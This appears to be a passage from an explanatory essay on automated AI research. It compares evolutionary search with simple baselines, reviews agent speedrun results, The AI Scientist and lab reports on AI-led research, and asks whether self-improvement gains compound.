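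The advantage disappears if there is only one improvement to find, since both methods then need 20 attempts, or if a stronger model can make all three improvements in one attempt. An archive is better than keeping only the single best program only when an improvement at first lowers the score, or when two different lines of work turn out to be combinable.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni and colleagues (2026) tested how often this extra machinery helps by comparing evolutionary systems with two simple methods. One sampled programs independently, and the other showed the model some of its earlier attempts without an elaborate selection procedure. They ran the comparison on mathematical problems of the kind AlphaEvolve had tackled, agent design, and machine learning competitions. The simple methods matched or beat the evolutionary systems in all three areas.

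The results on the mathematical problems are particularly relevant to Clune's argument. How an expert described the problem and what the expert put in the prompt mattered more than how the search chose its parents. For instance, someone looking for a large arrangement of points can search for the points themselves or for a program that generates them, and searching for the program may be far easier. People, rather than the search, made that choice. In agent design, scores on small sets of problems were noisy, so the search often picked an agent that had scored well by luck. A hand-designed method that takes the majority vote of several answers did best.

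An impressive result from an evolutionary system is therefore weak evidence for evolution unless a simpler search with the same model and budget has failed. AlphaEvolve's discoveries still stand, because the matrix method is correct and the scheduling rule saves the same amount of computing however they were found. The experiment without evolution isn't refuted either, since the matrix problem may have needed many small steps.

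Results on training methods are also mixed. Yang's *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that AI can search more configurations of learning algorithms than researchers can explore by hand. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang and colleagues used evolutionary search to cut the training time of a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. But the ideas tended to stop improving early, and the public record was already many times faster. When they instead used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose better ideas, its average idea improved but its best ideas did not, because it settled on simple ones. This supports the case for preserving variety.

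### Plain agents on the same problem

A strong model may already be able to do much of what an archive does. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect ran 18 frontier models 153 times on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Each agent got eight graphics processors, a rulebook and an instruction to keep reducing the number of steps. The agents had no internet access and no evolutionary program to manage their ideas. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the best human recipe needed 2,600.

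Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 3,010 steps in a day and 2,726 after almost nine days, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record. The choice of model mattered far more than the software around it. After 24 hours, models running in Claude Code ranged from 3,010 to 3,205 steps, while Kimi K3 reached 3,125 and 3,135 in two different pieces of software. The results are noisy and neither piece of software was an archive-based search, so the evidence is only indirect, but it suggests that a laboratory gains more from a better model than from a better way of organising the same one.

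The best agents also rechecked their earlier decisions. After adopting a change, they removed older ones to check whether they still helped, and they retested ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs that hurt separately but helped together. One late retest saved 31 steps. Weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after a single trial, or mistook their own programming errors for evidence against an idea.

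Clune wanted an archive to do this, but here the model did it by keeping notes. That is awkward for the case for archives, because an archive with a selection formula is itself hand-designed, and Clune's reasoning about vision features suggests that a learned ability might replace it. His supporters could answer that the behaviour confirms the value of stepping stones, however they are stored. Both points seem right, but if plain agents keep improving, only the case for stepping stones will still hold.

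None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful recipes combined ingredients similar to published ones, and almost every model found the same ideas. Prime Intellect doubts that they would necessarily help with large models.

### The AI Scientist

The benchmarks so far supply a score for every idea, whereas a researcher also has to choose a topic and decide whether a result is worth reporting. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe The AI Scientist, which attempts all of this. Clune is one of the senior researchers on the project. The system works in four stages:

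1. It builds an archive of research ideas and discards those too similar to published work.
2. It writes code and runs experiments, branching from the most promising versions.
3. It writes a paper, including the figures and citations.
4. An automated reviewer scores the paper.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers written by an AI system to a conference workshop, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The researchers had agreed to withdraw it regardless.

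The achievement is real but modest, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and at that rate about two of three typical papers would get in. The researchers did not edit the three papers, but they picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They judged none of them good enough for the main conference. They also list frequent faults, including undeveloped ideas, experiments that don't implement the stated idea, and false citations.

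The automated reviewer's errors pose a deeper problem for open-ended search. Yamada and colleagues found that it agreed with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with each other. But it accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, whereas human reviewers in an earlier study made that mistake 17% of the time. An archive that relied on this reviewer would soon fill with weak papers, and the search would then build on them. A language model with these errors is therefore an imperfect way to decide what is worth keeping, a question that Clune left open.

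Yamada and colleagues also report that newer language models write better papers within the same system, and that paper quality rises with the compute used for experiments. The automated reviewer scored the papers, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that scaling up the underlying models will also improve the automated scientist.

### Research inside the large laboratories

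The companies that scale up models are automating their research too. OpenAI, for instance, has reported that its GPT-5.5 model developed a method that made text generation more than 20% faster. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use AI to assist their researchers but earn their money by selling models, while Recursive treats the self-improvement loop as the product.

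Nearly all the figures on automated AI research come from AI companies. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to its products and systems in May. In September, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role, so outsiders can't tell whether a different judge would have given the same ratings.

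The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI again measured this itself. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

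A large share of the work does not imply a large increase in speed. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *f* of a project's work and does it *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

If *f* is 26% and AI does that part three times as fast, the whole project goes 1.21 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to take over at least half of the work. The formula leaves out the help AI gives with work it doesn't lead, and it assumes that people would otherwise have done the same experiments. But it shows how Anthropic's 26% can be consistent with the company's September 2026 system card, in which it reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

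That assessment may soon be out of date. In *AI #193*, thezvi quotes the amended prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company says it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Companies have to use a prospectus to warn investors of things that might happen, so the statement is not a measurement, but it does show that Anthropic considers the change close enough to disclose.

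Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* treats substantial automation of AI research as possible in the near term, partly because so much of that research is finding optimisations in complex software. The results from Recursive, AlphaEvolve and Prime Intellect are all optimisations of this kind. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI can choose a research direction whose value will become clear only after a year of expensive training.

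### Whether the gains compound

Socher's prediction that the advantage will compound is the most important difference between a useful research tool and a runaway process. Suppose a system needs ten weeks to make itself 10% better at research, and every later 10% is equally hard to find. Each round then takes 1/1.1 of the time of the one before. Added together, infinitely many rounds would take

10 × (1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + …) = 110 weeks.

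No physical system can grow to infinity. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions normally slow such growth long before that point, but nobody knows when they would start to matter for AI research. If each 10% increase in the system's speed took 15% more work than the last, each round would last about 4.5% longer than the one before (1.15/1.1 ≈ 1.045), and progress would slow down. The outcome depends on whether the system improves faster than its problems get harder.

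Recursive has not published results from a series of rounds that would show which of these is happening. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes one short series, in which a system called A-Evolve-Training worked for four rounds to improve a language model with 30 billion parameters. The system changed its approach in response to earlier results, but the gains were modest. In the same article, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, argues that a system can't improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. His condition is probably too strict, since better algorithms help on existing chips.

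### Three ways to classify it

Recursive's supporters can see the Eureka Machine as an AI-generating algorithm. It works on architecture, training methods and data, which cover much of Clune's three pillars, and it chooses what to try next. That fits the looser sense in which Clune now uses the term. It doesn't meet the strict definition, because people chose Flint's purpose and the kind of model it would be, and the search relied on language models that other people had designed and trained.

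A defender of scaling can describe automated AI research as the manual path with faster workers. Human researchers now have assistants that write code and run experiments overnight, and these assistants exist because companies scaled up pretraining and reinforcement learning. This description fits the findings that better models matter more than better software around them, and that automated researchers mostly recombine published ideas. It fits less well when the system itself picks the next experiment, because a human is no longer doing the researcher's job.

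Automated AI research may be a mixture that Clune's 2019 division doesn't fit. He contrasted people who design AI with an algorithm that learns to produce it from almost nothing. In automated research systems, a model produced by the human-designed pipeline proposes changes to that pipeline. Even *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of the company's main investors, presents self-improvement as a complement to pretraining. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* similarly expects progress from an organised process with many parts rather than from a single intelligence that improves itself.

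These descriptions matter only if they lead to different expectations:

| Observation | AI-generating algorithm | Faster workers | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and compute, but no archive or open-ended search | Much worse results | Little difference | Worse results only on problems that need many steps |
| A better language model in the same search | Helps, but the search keeps its advantage | Explains most of the improvement | Helps, and makes a simple search sufficient for more problems |
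| Pace of improvement at constant compute | Rises from one round to the next | Rises once, then settles | Rises where tests are quick and cheap, and slowly elsewhere |
| New designs | Increasingly unlike human ones | Combinations of published methods | Unfamiliar in chip programs and optimisers, familiar in overall architecture |
| Which companies lead | Those with the best search | Those with the most compute and the best models | Those with both |

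On the first row, the evidence so far favours the mixture. Evolution helped with AlphaEvolve's matrix problem, but simple methods did just as well in all three areas that Gideoni and colleagues studied. On the second and fourth rows, the results of Prime Intellect and The AI Scientist are closer to what we would expect from faster workers. On the third, nobody has published enough rounds at constant compute to judge. Recursive could supply the most useful evidence by having the Eureka Machine and plain agents that keep only their best result each build a model like Flint, using the same language models and computing budget.
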